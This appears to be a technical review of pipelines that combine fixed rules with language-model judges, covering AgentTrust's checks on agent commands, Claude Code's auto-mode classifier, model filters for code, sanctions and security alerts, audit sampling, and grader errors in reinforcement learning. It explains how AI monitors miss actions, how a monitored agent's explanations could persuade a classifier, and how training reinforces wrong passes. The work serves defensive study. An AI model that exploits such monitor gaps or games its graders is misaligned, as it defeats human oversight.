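Handschuh and colleagues describe two versions. In the strict union, a missing answer from the model counts as a hold, so their sample program holds every payment until the model returns a usable verdict. In the version with a rule floor, the rules' verdict stands when the model gives no answer, and the model's absence is recorded.

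| Scanner | Model | Strict union | Rule floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Pass | Hold, set by the scanner | Hold, set by the scanner |
| Pass | Hold | Hold, set by the model | Hold, set by the model |
| Pass | Timeout | Hold, no answer from the model | Pass, model absent |
| Pass | "Unclear" | Hold, set by the model | Hold, set by the model |
| Block | Timeout | Block, set by the scanner | Block, set by the scanner |

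An "unclear" reply should lead to a hold in both versions, because it means a working model had trouble with the case. A timeout is usually much weaker evidence about the case.

Whether to hold every case or fall back on the rules during a model outage depends on how much harm each would do. With the example rates from the previous section, holding everything stops 891 acceptable cases for each bad one that the rules would have passed. A working model causes only about 56 false alarms per extra catch. A team for which a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms should use the model while it works and fall back on the rules when it doesn't. Holding is more attractive if outages are short, because the pipeline can rerun the model once it is back and lift most of the holds without taking up anyone's time. Holding is also better if the people under review can affect whether the model returns a verdict,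 for instance by submitting more text than it can process.

The rules can also fail to return a verdict, as they do in the sample program when a payment has no amount. Handschuh and colleagues recommend a cautious default in that case too.

AgentTrust, a program that checks an AI agent's commands before they run, sends a command to human review if its judging model lacks an access key, times out, or returns an error or an unreadable reply. Yang (2026) wrote 13 automated tests to catch later code changes that break this requirement or three others.

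### How a silent override breaks the guarantee

A pipeline can follow all four steps and still release cases that it should hold, if some other piece of code changes a verdict on the way. Handschuh and colleagues call this a "Silent Rule Override". One example is the helper function mentioned earlier, which recorded a "yes" whenever the judging model was unreachable. It was part of a comparison system built for a hackathon, and it also altered two kinds of reply before the rules saw them:

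- It changed "yes" to "no" when a text pattern marked an answer as vague. This could only tighten the result.
- It replaced "unclear" with "yes" or "no", depending on the pattern.

The rules then worked correctly on false inputs. During an outage, any case without another objection would go through, and the stored verdict would look like the model's approval. The only trace of the change was a note in the text giving the reason. A rule floor is better because it at least records that the model was absent. Another hackathon entry recorded a reply in the wrong format as "clean".

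The team fixes this by storing the model's reply unchanged and writing any correction as a visible rule. If the correction can only tighten the verdict, the team can add it to the union as another source.

The company can also test for the problem by trying every combination of scanner verdict and model result. The scanner has three possible verdicts (pass, hold and block), and the model has six results (the same three, plus "unclear", an unreadable reply and a timeout), which makes 18 combinations. The outcome should never be looser than the scanner's verdict. In the strict version, a release should also pass only if the model returned a pass. The test has to run through the whole pipeline, because testing the rules alone would have missed the helper function.

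### What the model adds in tests

The largest gains come from another hackathon entry, an agent that pays invoices. It used Apertus v1.5, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, and its test set contained 500 invented invoices, 300 of which must not be paid.

| Design | Wrongly paid, of 300 | Wrongly paid on an earlier set, of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 178 | 337 |
| Code checks alone | 89 | 174 |
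| Strict union | 0 | 29 |

The team ran the earlier set blind, before adding some of its checks, so 29 of 600 (about 5%) is the better guide to performance on new invoices. That is still far fewer than the roughly 98 that would have slipped through if the model and the checks had failed independently, because they tended to fail on different invoices. Invented data may exaggerate this difference, for example if each bad invoice contains one planted fault that only one of the two can detect. Handschuh and colleagues took the figures from the entry's stored result files and did not rerun the test.

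The union also wrongly held 7 of the 200 good invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone.

AgentTrust uses roughly 170 rules to sort an agent's commands into allow, warn, block and review. In the version that combines these rules with a language model, a block by the rules is final. The program sends every other command to DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, and takes the stricter of the two verdicts.

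| Test set | Design | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions flagged | Verdicts exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 actions | Rules alone | 5.4% | 2.3% | 95.0% |
| 300 actions | Rules and model | 0.8% | 9.0% | 88.0% |
| 630 actions | Rules alone | 6.4% | 2.1% | 95.4% |
| 630 actions | Rules and model | 0.3% | 4.8% | 90.5% |

In the larger set, misses fell from 22 to 1 and false alarms rose from 4 to 9. In the smaller set, misses fell from 7 to 1 and false alarms rose from 3 to 12. Many of the new false alarms came from routine commands, such as copying files to a test server, that the model had no way to identify as routine.

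On the larger set, the number of exactly right verdicts fell by 31, and safe actions account for only 5 of these. Yang attributes the lower accuracy to safe actions outnumbering dangerous ones, but this set has 188 safe actions and 344 dangerous ones. The model can't loosen a correct block, so at least 26 of the errors must be actions that deserved a warning and received something stricter. The false-alarm rate covers only safe actions, so it leaves these out. A team that measures only that rate will underestimate how often its model is too strict.

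Yang also ran a pilot in which the program consulted the model only when the rules had returned "warn" or "review". This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses (roughly five of six catches on the set of 300 actions), with about 30% of the added false alarms. The false-alarm figure is puzzling because the paper counts any verdict other than "allow" on a safe action as a false alarm. A safe action that the rules have marked "warn" or "review" is therefore already a false alarm, and consulting the model can't add another.

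A follow-up paper, also called *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), has a clearer result. It lets the model tighten a verdict only when the model reports high confidence, and only as far as "warn" or "review". On the 630 actions, misses fell from 6.1% to 0.9% while false alarms stayed at 2.1%. The right confidence threshold differed between providers. Handschuh and colleagues give a model's confidence no weight in accepting its claims, but using confidence to tighten verdicts is less risky, because a poorly calibrated score can lose some of the model's catches or add false alarms but can't weaken the rules.

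These tests probably understate what the model adds, because Yang had written new rules for cases in the larger set that the program missed at first. On a new set, the rules alone were right 48% of the time, and four models were right between 84% and 85% of the time. An extra pack of rules for cloud commands raised the rules' score to 56%, but didn't help in three categories where a harmless command and a harmful one can look alike. For example, an engineer who is debugging and a thief may use the same command to read a password.

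Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often rules and models miss the same cases, using 560 actions that should have been blocked. The rules missed 13.4% and one model missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.4% of the actions, and in fact both missed 1.3%, or 7 actions. Two models that each missed 10.5% would both have missed about 1.1% if their errors were independent, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. A team that already has one model is therefore likely to catch more by adding good rules than by adding a second model.

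The models in this test read the actions themselves, not just the rules' findings, and nobody tried to fool both layers at once. The figures also include referrals to a human reviewer as catches. When Yang counted them as misses instead, five conclusions reversed, though the contrast between the two kinds of pair remained.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a related design in everyday work. In its auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the order in which the program decides, and the first step that matches wins:

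1. The program applies the permission rules that the user or their organisation has written. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule puts it to the user, and a narrow allow rule lets it run.
2. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, run without review, with some exceptions.
3. The classifier decides nearly everything else.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another way.

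The classifier can't undo a deny rule, because the program applies the rule first. Anthropic recommends a deny rule over an instruction to the classifier for actions that must never run. The design differs from a pure strictest-verdict design in two ways. The classifier doesn't normally see an action that a narrow allow rule has approved, so it can't tighten that verdict. And when no rule applies, the classifier decides whether to allow or block the action.

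Broad allow rules would let most actions skip the classifier. To avoid constant prompts, many users have written rules that let the agent run any shell command or any Python program. Auto mode suspends these rules and restores them when the user leaves it. An optional setting suspends every allow rule for shell commands, which brings the design closer to a strict union but makes routine commands slower.

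A missing verdict, which Anthropic says can result from timeouts, server errors or unreadable replies, among other causes, almost always stops the action. If the conversation is too long for the program's own classifier request, an interactive session asks the user, and a session without a user doesn't run the action. If a separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request, the agent is told that the action hasn't been judged unsafe, and the denial doesn't count towards the limit on repeated blocks. When Anthropic's server does the reviewing, the program can also deny an action that other software has changed since the review, because the verdict applied only to the original version.

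Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports error rates for a two-stage classifier. A fast filter errs towards blocking, and a slower step then reasons about whatever the filter flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

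The second stage can only clear what the first has flagged. It removed about 95% of the false alarms and roughly tripled the misses. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These figures also come from an older classifier model than the current default.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This keeps the monitored agent from persuading the classifier that its actions are justified. When Anthropic included that text, the classifier did worse on the overreaching actions.

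In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans and published a comparison with human reviewers in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the vendor replaced a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, only 6 more than auto mode alone.

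The testers had less at stake than developers working on their own code, and the study compared only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show who raises more false alarms. Still, the gap is too large for these limits to explain easily, and it is consistent with users approving 97% of permission prompts in actual use. Anthropic also found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the task. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

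### When false alarms pile up

In a strict union, no source can cancel another's false alarm. Five independent checks that each flag 5% of fine cases would together hold about 23% of them. Test sets tend to understate this problem because they contain so many bad cases. In AgentTrust's larger set, where more than half of the actions were dangerous, the model added 21 catches and 5 false alarms on safe actions. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, the same rates would produce more than 400 false alarms per catch.

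Too many holds can also lead to misses, because the people who handle them stop looking closely and approve them by reflex. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is a serious objection, and it limits how many sources a team should add. But a team can reduce false alarms without letting the model overrule the rules. It can start by removing sources that catch nothing new. Yang found that a pack of cloud rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that three models together had missed.

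The team can also make false alarms less disruptive. When Claude Code's classifier blocks a harmless command, the agent usually finds another way, and the user gets a prompt only after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Telling the model which servers and repositories belong to the company should prevent some false alarms. If neither is enough, the team can limit the model to milder verdicts, as the second version of AgentTrust does.

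### When a hold does the harm

Handschuh and colleagues advise against the strict union when both errors are about equally bad or when caution itself does harm. They recommend that the pipeline instead report the disagreement as "unclear" or pass it to a person.

An outcome that is cautious in one case can be dangerous in another. If version 4.3 contains only the repair for a flaw that attackers are already using, holding it leaves the flaw open. The company therefore needs a separate order of outcomes for urgent repairs, agreed in advance. (XACML's "permit-overrides" rule sets the opposite priority, with a permit outranking a denial.) Stopping an AI agent can also cause harm if it is halfway through moving customer records between databases.

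Even an ordinary hold is safe only if someone reviews it. If nobody is on call at the weekend, a hold placed on Friday evening acts as a block until Monday. Each hold should have a named reviewer, a deadline, and a rule for what happens when the deadline passes.

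## Letting the model clear alarms that a rule has raised

Letting a model clear alarms leaves people fewer to review, which a model that can only tighten verdicts never does. This is attractive where most alarms are false, but clearing an alarm takes more evidence than confirming it. A developer can confirm the command injection in export.py with one file name that makes the server run an attacker's command. To clear it, the developer has to show that no file name can do this, whoever sends it and whichever part of the application passes it to line 88.

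*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* illustrates the difference with a flaw in an Android audio driver, the code that lets the operating system control the sound hardware. The driver takes a number from another program, rejects it if it is above 16, and uses it to decide how far to write into a list with 16 places. The driver can still write past the end of the list, although the check appears to prevent this, because the number is 64 bits long and the driver copies it into a 32-bit variable after the check. The value −4,294,967,279 passes because it is below 16, but the shortened copy equals 17.

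A language-model filter and human reviewers had both missed this flaw, although the vendor had a patch for it. The dismissal looks convincing to anyone who reads only the check and the write, but a single unusual value makes it wrong.

The same problem arises outside software. A bank that clears a sanctions alert because the customer's date of birth doesn't match has to check that date against every one on file for the listed person. A security analyst who closes an alert has to rule out every way the activity could be part of an attack.

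### Filters for warnings about code

At Tencent, a Chinese technology company, a developer spends about ten minutes on each alarm from the code scanner. If the developer calls the alarm false, a second reviewer spends about ten more. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could take over some of this work. They used 433 alarms from the company's advertising software, 328 of them false and 105 real.

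In the most accurate method, a program extracts the conditions along the path to the suspected bug, and a model judges whether any execution could meet them all.

| Model | False alarms cleared | Real bugs cleared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 25% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 98% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 12% |

Du and colleagues call the share of real bugs kept "high" in their summary, but they note that it falls short of the 90% that companies expect. They tried 24 combinations of method and model, using four models that are now old. Only two combinations kept at least 90% of the real bugs, and those two cleared only about a quarter of the false alarms.

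The errors were concentrated in complicated code. In cases where every method failed, the function with the alarm was on average 96 lines longer than usual for the dataset and had 21 more conditional statements. A team could write a rule that sends alarms in very long functions straight to a person.

The true miss rate may be higher than the one in the table, because the model was graded against the judgments of Tencent's own reviewers. If a reviewer had wrongly dismissed a bug like the one in the audio driver, a model that also dismissed it would have been marked correct.

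A model can save reviewers time even if it isn't allowed to clear alarms. Du and colleagues report that reading the model's explanation cut the time to validate an alarm from about ten minutes to about three, even when parts of the explanation were inaccurate. A model that only proposes dismissals could therefore save much of the reviewing time, as long as reviewers don't miss more bugs when they work faster.

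Newer filters wrongly clear fewer real bugs. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *VulnSAGE* a system that cleared 89 of 97 false alarms and 5 of 90 real defects. *QASecClaw* (2026) cut false alarms from 560 to 64 on the OWASP benchmark, a public collection of test cases for security scanners, while the share of flaws found fell by 3.1%. Purpose-written test cases are probably easier to judge than a large company's code. In both systems, the model still decides whether a warning stays.

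### EVIDENT: the model prepares the test and an analyser decides

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* presents EVIDENT, a system that handles warnings about drivers in the Android kernel, the core of the operating system. An existing analyser called Frama-C/Eva, not the model, decides whether to clear each warning. Frama-C/Eva is sound, meaning it accounts for every possible execution of the program it examines. It may raise false alarms, but when it rules out an error, the error can't occur in that program.

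The kernel is too large for such a precise analysis, so EVIDENT has a model prepare a smaller program:

1. The original detector reports where untrusted data enters, where the error might occur, and which functions and lines the data passes through in between. The model can't change this report.
2. The model writes a harness, a short C program that sets up the objects the driver needs and then calls the driver's real code.
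3. Every number that an attacker could control must keep the full range of its type. The model chooses where the number enters, but not which values it can take.
4. Three checks examine the harness. If one fails, the model receives the error message and can try again a limited number of times.
5. The analyser examines the harness, first with a quick setting and then with a more precise one.
6. EVIDENT clears the warning only if the harness passed every check and the analyser ruled out the error. It keeps the warning if the analyser could not rule out the error, and also if there is no usable harness or result.

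The second step is dangerous because the analyser checks only what the model wrote, so the model can change the verdict. For the audio driver, a model might build into the harness the assumption that the number lies between 0 and 16, as it does in normal use. The analyser would correctly find no error in that harness, and EVIDENT would clear an alarm about a real flaw.

Each of the three checks targets a mistake that models made in practice. One compares the range of each input when the harness creates it with its range when the driver receives it, to catch harnesses that discard the dangerous values in between. Another confirms that the analysis reached the suspicious line. In one harness, an object with the wrong layout had stopped the analysis early, so the lack of an alarm was no evidence of safety, as with the 26 unread files in version 4.2. The third looks for skipped steps on the reported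 path, as happened when a model left a function unconnected and the driver took a fallback route.

The test set contained 200 real warnings, 160 of them false alarms and 40 confirmed bugs. The comparison included two systems in which the model decides. BugLens is an earlier filter, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which could search the whole kernel source.

| System | Model | False alarms cleared, of 160 | Real bugs cleared, of 40 |
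|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | GPT-5.5 | 102 | 0 |
| EVIDENT | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 0 |
| EVIDENT | GLM-5.1 | 94 | 0 |
| EVIDENT | GPT-5.4 mini | 78 | 0 |
| BugLens | GPT-5.5 | 127 | 14 |
| BugLens | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 127 | 14 |
| BugLens | GLM-5.1 | 132 | 17 |
| BugLens | GPT-5.4 mini | 28 | 4 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid misses | GPT-5.5 | 123 | 11 |

EVIDENT cleared between 48.8% and 63.8% of the false alarms and no confirmed bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the decision, it cleared between 27.5% and 45.0% of the bugs. Codex cleared fewer bugs when told to be cautious, but it still cleared 11 of 40.

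A team that compared only overall accuracy would pick the wrong system. With GPT-5.5, BugLens classified 76.5% of the warnings correctly and EVIDENT 71.0%. BugLens cleared 25 more false alarms than EVIDENT but also 14 more real bugs, so it saved fewer than two reviews for each additional bug it missed.

In this test, weaker models made EVIDENT less useful but not less safe. GPT-5.4 mini left 47 warnings unresolved, compared with one for GPT-5.5, and the unresolved warnings stayed in the queue.

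Variants of the system show which parts keep it from clearing real bugs. When GPT-5.5 could choose the input values and no checks ran, the system cleared 116 false alarms and 9 bugs. When GPT-5.5 had to use full ranges, still without the checks, the system cleared 99 false alarms and one bug. In another variant, GPT-5.5 received the finished harnesses and the analyser's results and made the final decision. It cleared four real bugs, and four fewer false alarms than the analyser did. For three of those bugs, its reasoning was wrong about how C handles whole numbers. The audio driver's flaw is hard to see because of the same subject.

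These results have limits. The team debugged the three checks on the same 200 warnings used in the comparison, though it used harnesses from a different model and finalized the checks beforehand. One detector supplied 39 of the 40 bugs. The checks catch known kinds of mistake, so a new kind could still hide a bug. They also rely on the model not trying to evade them. EVIDENT left 98 of the 200 warnings for people to review and took about ten minutes and $0.50 per warning with GPT-5.5.

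The approach also needs an analyser that can settle the question, and the company in the example probably has none that can determine whether only staff can reach the export feature. It can still divide the work in a similar way. When the server refuses a request made without a login, that tests only one route to line 88. So a program should list every web address the application serves and try each one, because the model could leave out the one that matters. The model should help write requests that get far enough to reach the export code.

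### Sanctions screening

Banks compare their customers' names with lists of sanctioned people. Most of the resulting alerts are false, and a junior analyst clears them by following a written policy for checking names and dates of birth. Huyut tested whether open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers, could do this. He registered his hypotheses and statistical tests before running the models on the study data, so that he couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

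The test data included 12,200 invented customer records, 1,200 of which described people on the UK or EU sanctions lists, sometimes with a variant spelling or a small error in the date of birth. A name-matching program raised 5,823 alerts. The policy allowed an analyst to clear an alert only if the date of birth conflicted with every listed date or the name differed from every listed name and alias. Small discrepancies, such as a swapped day and month, did not count as conflicts.

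The comparison was a simple rule that cleared an alert only when the dates conflicted.

| Who decides | Innocent customers sent to an investigator, per 1,000 screened | Listed people cleared, original analysis | Listed people cleared, corrected analysis (of 1,097) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 24.4 | 1.8% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.9 | 1.9% | 21 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 7.0 | 2.2% | 24 |
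| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6 | 1.5% | 17 |

The models saved work mainly because they could judge names. Some invented customers had the same date of birth as a listed person but a different, similar-looking surname. The date rule had to pass all of these on, while Gemma cleared nearly all of them.

#### An error that reversed the safety result

In the original analysis, all three models passed the safety test, which required a miss rate no more than two percentage points above the rule's. Huyut then noticed that the rule should not have missed anyone, because he had given no listed customer a conflicting date.

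The rule's misses came from an error in the program that created the customers. When the program changed one digit of a day and got an impossible or very late date, it set the day to the 18th. If the listed day was between the 28th and the 31st, the difference was a real conflict under the policy rather than a small discrepancy, and the policy required clearing the customer. The error affected 21 customers. The rule correctly cleared those it saw, but the analysis counted these as misses and credited the models for escalating customers they should have cleared.

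Without those 21 customers, all three models failed. The data could not rule out miss rates 2.5 to 3.2 points above the rule's, depending on the model. A pilot had already included two such customers, and the rule's miss rate there had risen from zero to 1.8%, but Huyut had not investigated the increase. Other teams can use the safeguard that eventually worked by running a simple rule whose correct results they know on the test set and explaining every error it makes before they measure a model.

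#### Misses before and during the model's review

Most misses happened before any model saw an alert. The name-matching program raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed people, and 62 of those 83 had Arabic-origin names in Turkish spelling. The models wrongly cleared between 17 and 24 of the people it did flag. Adding a search based on similarity in meaning and form, which could also use names in their original script, reduced the number of people with no alert from 83 to 61.

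The models also failed in different ways. DeepSeek gave conflicting dates as the reason in 18 of its 21 misses, mostly where the policy explicitly tolerated the discrepancy. In 11 of its 17 misses, Gemma treated a reordered or mistyped name as a different one. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen cleared the alert against its own stated assessment. Its structured reply typically described the name as a variant and the date as compatible, so it should have escalated the alert. A supervisor who read only the reason would have seen a correct analysis, even though the decision was wrong.

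Huyut recommends that a rule decide whether the dates conflict and that the model judge only the name, though he did not test this combination. The models assessed dates correctly in 98.3% to 98.5% of alerts, which is good for a language model but worse than a program would do by comparing the dates directly.

The case for letting models judge names is stronger. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) tested models on whether two records describe the same person or organisation. They scored 98% to 99%, compared with 91.3% for a rule-based matcher. However, the models' errors tended to involve names in different scripts. The task is also easier than clearing alerts, because it involves no policy that requires clear evidence before a dismissal.

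### Security alerts

Security teams at large companies receive alerts about unusual logins, programs and data transfers. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated such a company using public descriptions of Google's systems and planted attacks in its logs. Detection programs combined weak signals into alerts, and a model then decided which alerts to close.

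In one test, the programs detected 39 attacks and raised 32.7 false alarms a day. Gemini 4 reduced the false alarms to 3.3 a day but left 12 of the 39 attacks (31%) without any alert. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reduced them to 2.7 a day but lost 17 attacks (44%). One attack can cause several alerts, and Canale counts an attack as lost only when the model has closed all of them, so these percentages are not the share of attack alerts closed.

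He then added a policy that limits what the model may close. In the complete pipeline, rare and severe signals and any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more go directly to analysts. The model can close any other alert only if it classifies it as harmless with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

| Final stage | Simulated data | Detected attacks that depended on the model | Attacks lost | False alarms per day |
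|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | Original | None | 0 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 4 | Original | 25 of 127 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 | New | 23 of 128 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Small local model, one round of training | Original | 25 of 127 | 15 | 2.2 |
| Small local model, two rounds of training | Original | 25 of 127 | 0 | 10.2 |

The policy greatly reduced the damage the model could do, because about 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's judgment. Gemini 4 still wrongly closed 109 alerts that contained traces of attacks. The second row shows zero only because each of those attacks had caused another alert that stayed open. On new simulated data, four attacks had no other alert that stayed open.

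Better alerts also contributed to the improvement. In one simulation, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks flagged when it received alerts from a simpler program, and 67% when the alerts came from a program that linked related accounts and devices. The number of false alarms was the same in both cases. When the risk rule ran before the model instead of after it, the decisions stayed the same and the number of model calls fell by 19%.

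The confidence threshold gave little protection. The small local models reported a confidence of 0.9 for every answer because their training examples all contained that number, so every "harmless" verdict met the threshold.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) looked at what models do before they close an alert. They gave 1,247 alerts from recorded network activity to GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, along with tools for searching the surrounding logs. They tried five ways of organising the investigation, and the model dismissed at least 40.4% of the 225 attack alerts under each one.

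A common mistake was to treat an empty search as evidence that nothing had happened, when the model may only have searched for the wrong thing. With one method, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned something. Four of the five methods also retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, although a dismissal needs more evidence.

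Asking the model to review its own decisions made them less accurate. One method of self-review corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that requires either positive evidence of harmless activity or a sufficiently complete investigation before it dismisses an alert. One agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, barely more than the 18.0% that were real attacks. These results can't be attributed to the stricter standard for dismissals alone, because the system changed several things at once. The team also designed it after studying failures on the same alerts used to test it, and nearly all the attacks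 in those alerts were two kinds of website scan.

### How much work each lost case saves

Dividing the false alarms a filter removed by the real cases it lost makes these results easier to compare.

| Filter | Share of alarms that were real | False alarms removed | Real cases lost | Removed per case lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method at Tencent, Claude Opus 4 | 24% | 308 | 13 | 24 |
| VulnSAGE | 48% | 89 | 5 | 18 |
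| Gemma 4 31B on sanctions alerts, compared with the date rule | 40% | 291 | 17 | 17 |
| BugLens, GPT-5.5 | 20% | 127 | 14 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 on every security alert | 57% | 44 | 12 | 4 |

These ratios would be more favourable in everyday use, where a smaller share of alarms is real. Du and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of Tencent's alarms are false, counting records they had to leave out of the test. With nine false alarms for every real one, and the same error rates, the filter would remove about 70 false alarms for each real bug lost. At 10 to 20 minutes per alarm, that would save 12 to 23 hours of work. By the earlier break-even reasoning, losing one bug to save that time could be worthwhile if the bug is an ordinary crash in advertising software, but not if it lets an attacker into a payment system.

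In sanctions screening, listed people are so rare that the ratio would be far higher. But a bank has a legal duty not to serve them, so it can't simply weigh missing one against the hours saved.

### A mandatory rule before the model

The evidence supports letting a model clear alarms only under certain conditions. One is that a fixed rule determines which alarms the model may never clear. Canale's pipeline uses the risk score for this, Huyut's proposal uses the date comparison, and version 4.2 uses the scanner's severity rating.

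The rule has to use fields that the model can't write. The model must therefore not be able to lower a severity rating, and its stated confidence can serve only as an additional restriction. Attackers can also influence a model through text they write into the records it reads, which is another reason not to let it clear the most serious alarms.

### Evidence that a program can recheck

The model should supply something a program can test for each alarm it is allowed to clear. EVIDENT's harness is the strongest example, because anyone can rerun the checks and the analyser on it. A search of the live settings serves the same purpose for the password in version 4.2's test file.

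Simpler checks also catch some errors. A program that compared Qwen's assessments with its decisions would have stopped the 17 dismissals that contradicted the assessments. A program can also reject any dismissal based only on searches that found nothing.

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, apply the idea to money-laundering alerts. Their system requires the model to cite a stored record for each important claim and to list evidence against its conclusion. It then changes a fact, such as by removing a key transaction, and tests whether the recommendation and citations change accordingly. Valid citations make a decision easier to inspect but don't ensure that it is right. On synthetic data, 98% of the citations were valid, but the system scored only 0.62 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall for escalations.

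### A random audit of cleared alarms

The remaining condition is that a person regularly reviews a random sample of the cleared alarms. Huyut concludes that a bank should draw its review sample from the alerts the model dismissed, because investigators already see the ones it escalated.

A sample without errors doesn't prove that there are none. Suppose that a share p of the cleared alarms is real and an auditor checks n of them at random. The chance that the sample contains no real ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, makes this chance 5%:

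(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

The same formula applies to tests on known bad cases. EVIDENT cleared none of 40 real bugs, but the true rate at which it clears real bugs could still be as high as about 7%. Gemini 4 missed none of the first 25 attacks whose detection depended on it, but its true miss rate could still have been as high as about 11%. It then missed 4 of the next 23.

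For an audit, the limit shows how many real cases might be among the cleared alarms. The last column assumes the model clears 10,000 alarms a year.

| Cleared alarms checked, none real | Share that could still be real | Possible misses among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | About 720 |
| 100 | 3.0% | About 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 30 |

Checking 300 alarms at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, a small part of the roughly 1,670 hours that having the model clear 10,000 would save. But if even 30 misses a year would be unacceptable, the model shouldn't clear those alarms, because a sample of 1,000 isn't enough and a much larger one would use up most of the saving.

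The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every real case. If they would notice only 80% of them, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.25% instead of 1%. Auditors should examine the original evidence before they see the model's reason, and the team should occasionally include known bad cases to measure how many the auditors catch. The sample also has to be random, and the count should start again whenever the team changes the model, its instructions or the rules. An average can hide a problem in a small group, so serious alarms need their own sample.

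An audit measures the error rate but catches few of the individual errors. Checking 300 of 10,000 alarms finds only about 3% of the misses. When an audit finds a miss, the team should search for others with the same cause. Suppose a model like DeepSeek cleared a sanctioned customer because the date of birth differed by one digit from the one on the sanctions list. Once an auditor found the mistake, a program could list every other alarm the model had cleared for a date conflict and compare the dates again.

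## Letting a model overturn a rule's grade in training and evaluation

AI developers also combine rules and models to grade answers. A grader compares an answer with a reference solution and passes or fails it. The grade may count towards a benchmark score or serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to give the kind that score well. When a reviewing model passes an answer that a rule has failed, it is clearing an alarm. This is riskier in training, because the model being graded changes in response to its grades.

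### How a rare wrong acceptance becomes common

GRPO, a widely used training method, has the model write several answers to one question and compares their rewards. Each answer's advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question that is too hard for it, and all are wrong. If the grader fails them all, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. If the grader wrongly passes one, that answer gets a reward of 1, the group average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The passed answer then has an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led the grader to pass that answer, so it appears more often in later batches and is reinforced each time the grader passes it again.

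Failing a correct answer usually does less damage than passing a wrong one, because the model can learn to write the answer in a form the grader accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grading errors, describes a model that began to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected English.

### A correct answer that the rule rejects

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from trigonometry in which the reference answer is the angle π/4. A model answered 45°, which is the same angle in degrees, and the rule-based checker marked it wrong. A small language model that reviewed the answer multiplied 45 by π/180, got π/4 and marked it correct.

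When the rule-based checkers in the study passed an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time, but they failed about 14% of correct answers. They also failed correct answers more often when the answers came from stronger models, so this problem grows as models improve.

Huang and colleagues tested a hybrid in which a rule grades every answer and a model reviews only the rejections. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reviewer, recall (the share of correct answers that pass) rose by about 3 percentage points on fixed data, while precision (the share of passed answers that are correct) stayed above 98% on average. Used alone, the reviewer would have failed more than a fifth of the correct answers, partly because it overcomplicated easy cases.

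The results differ greatly between datasets, which these averages don't show. Recall and precision together give the number of answers that changed grade, shown here per 1,000 correct answers.

| Dataset | Correct answers rescued | Wrong answers newly passed |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 25 | 7 |
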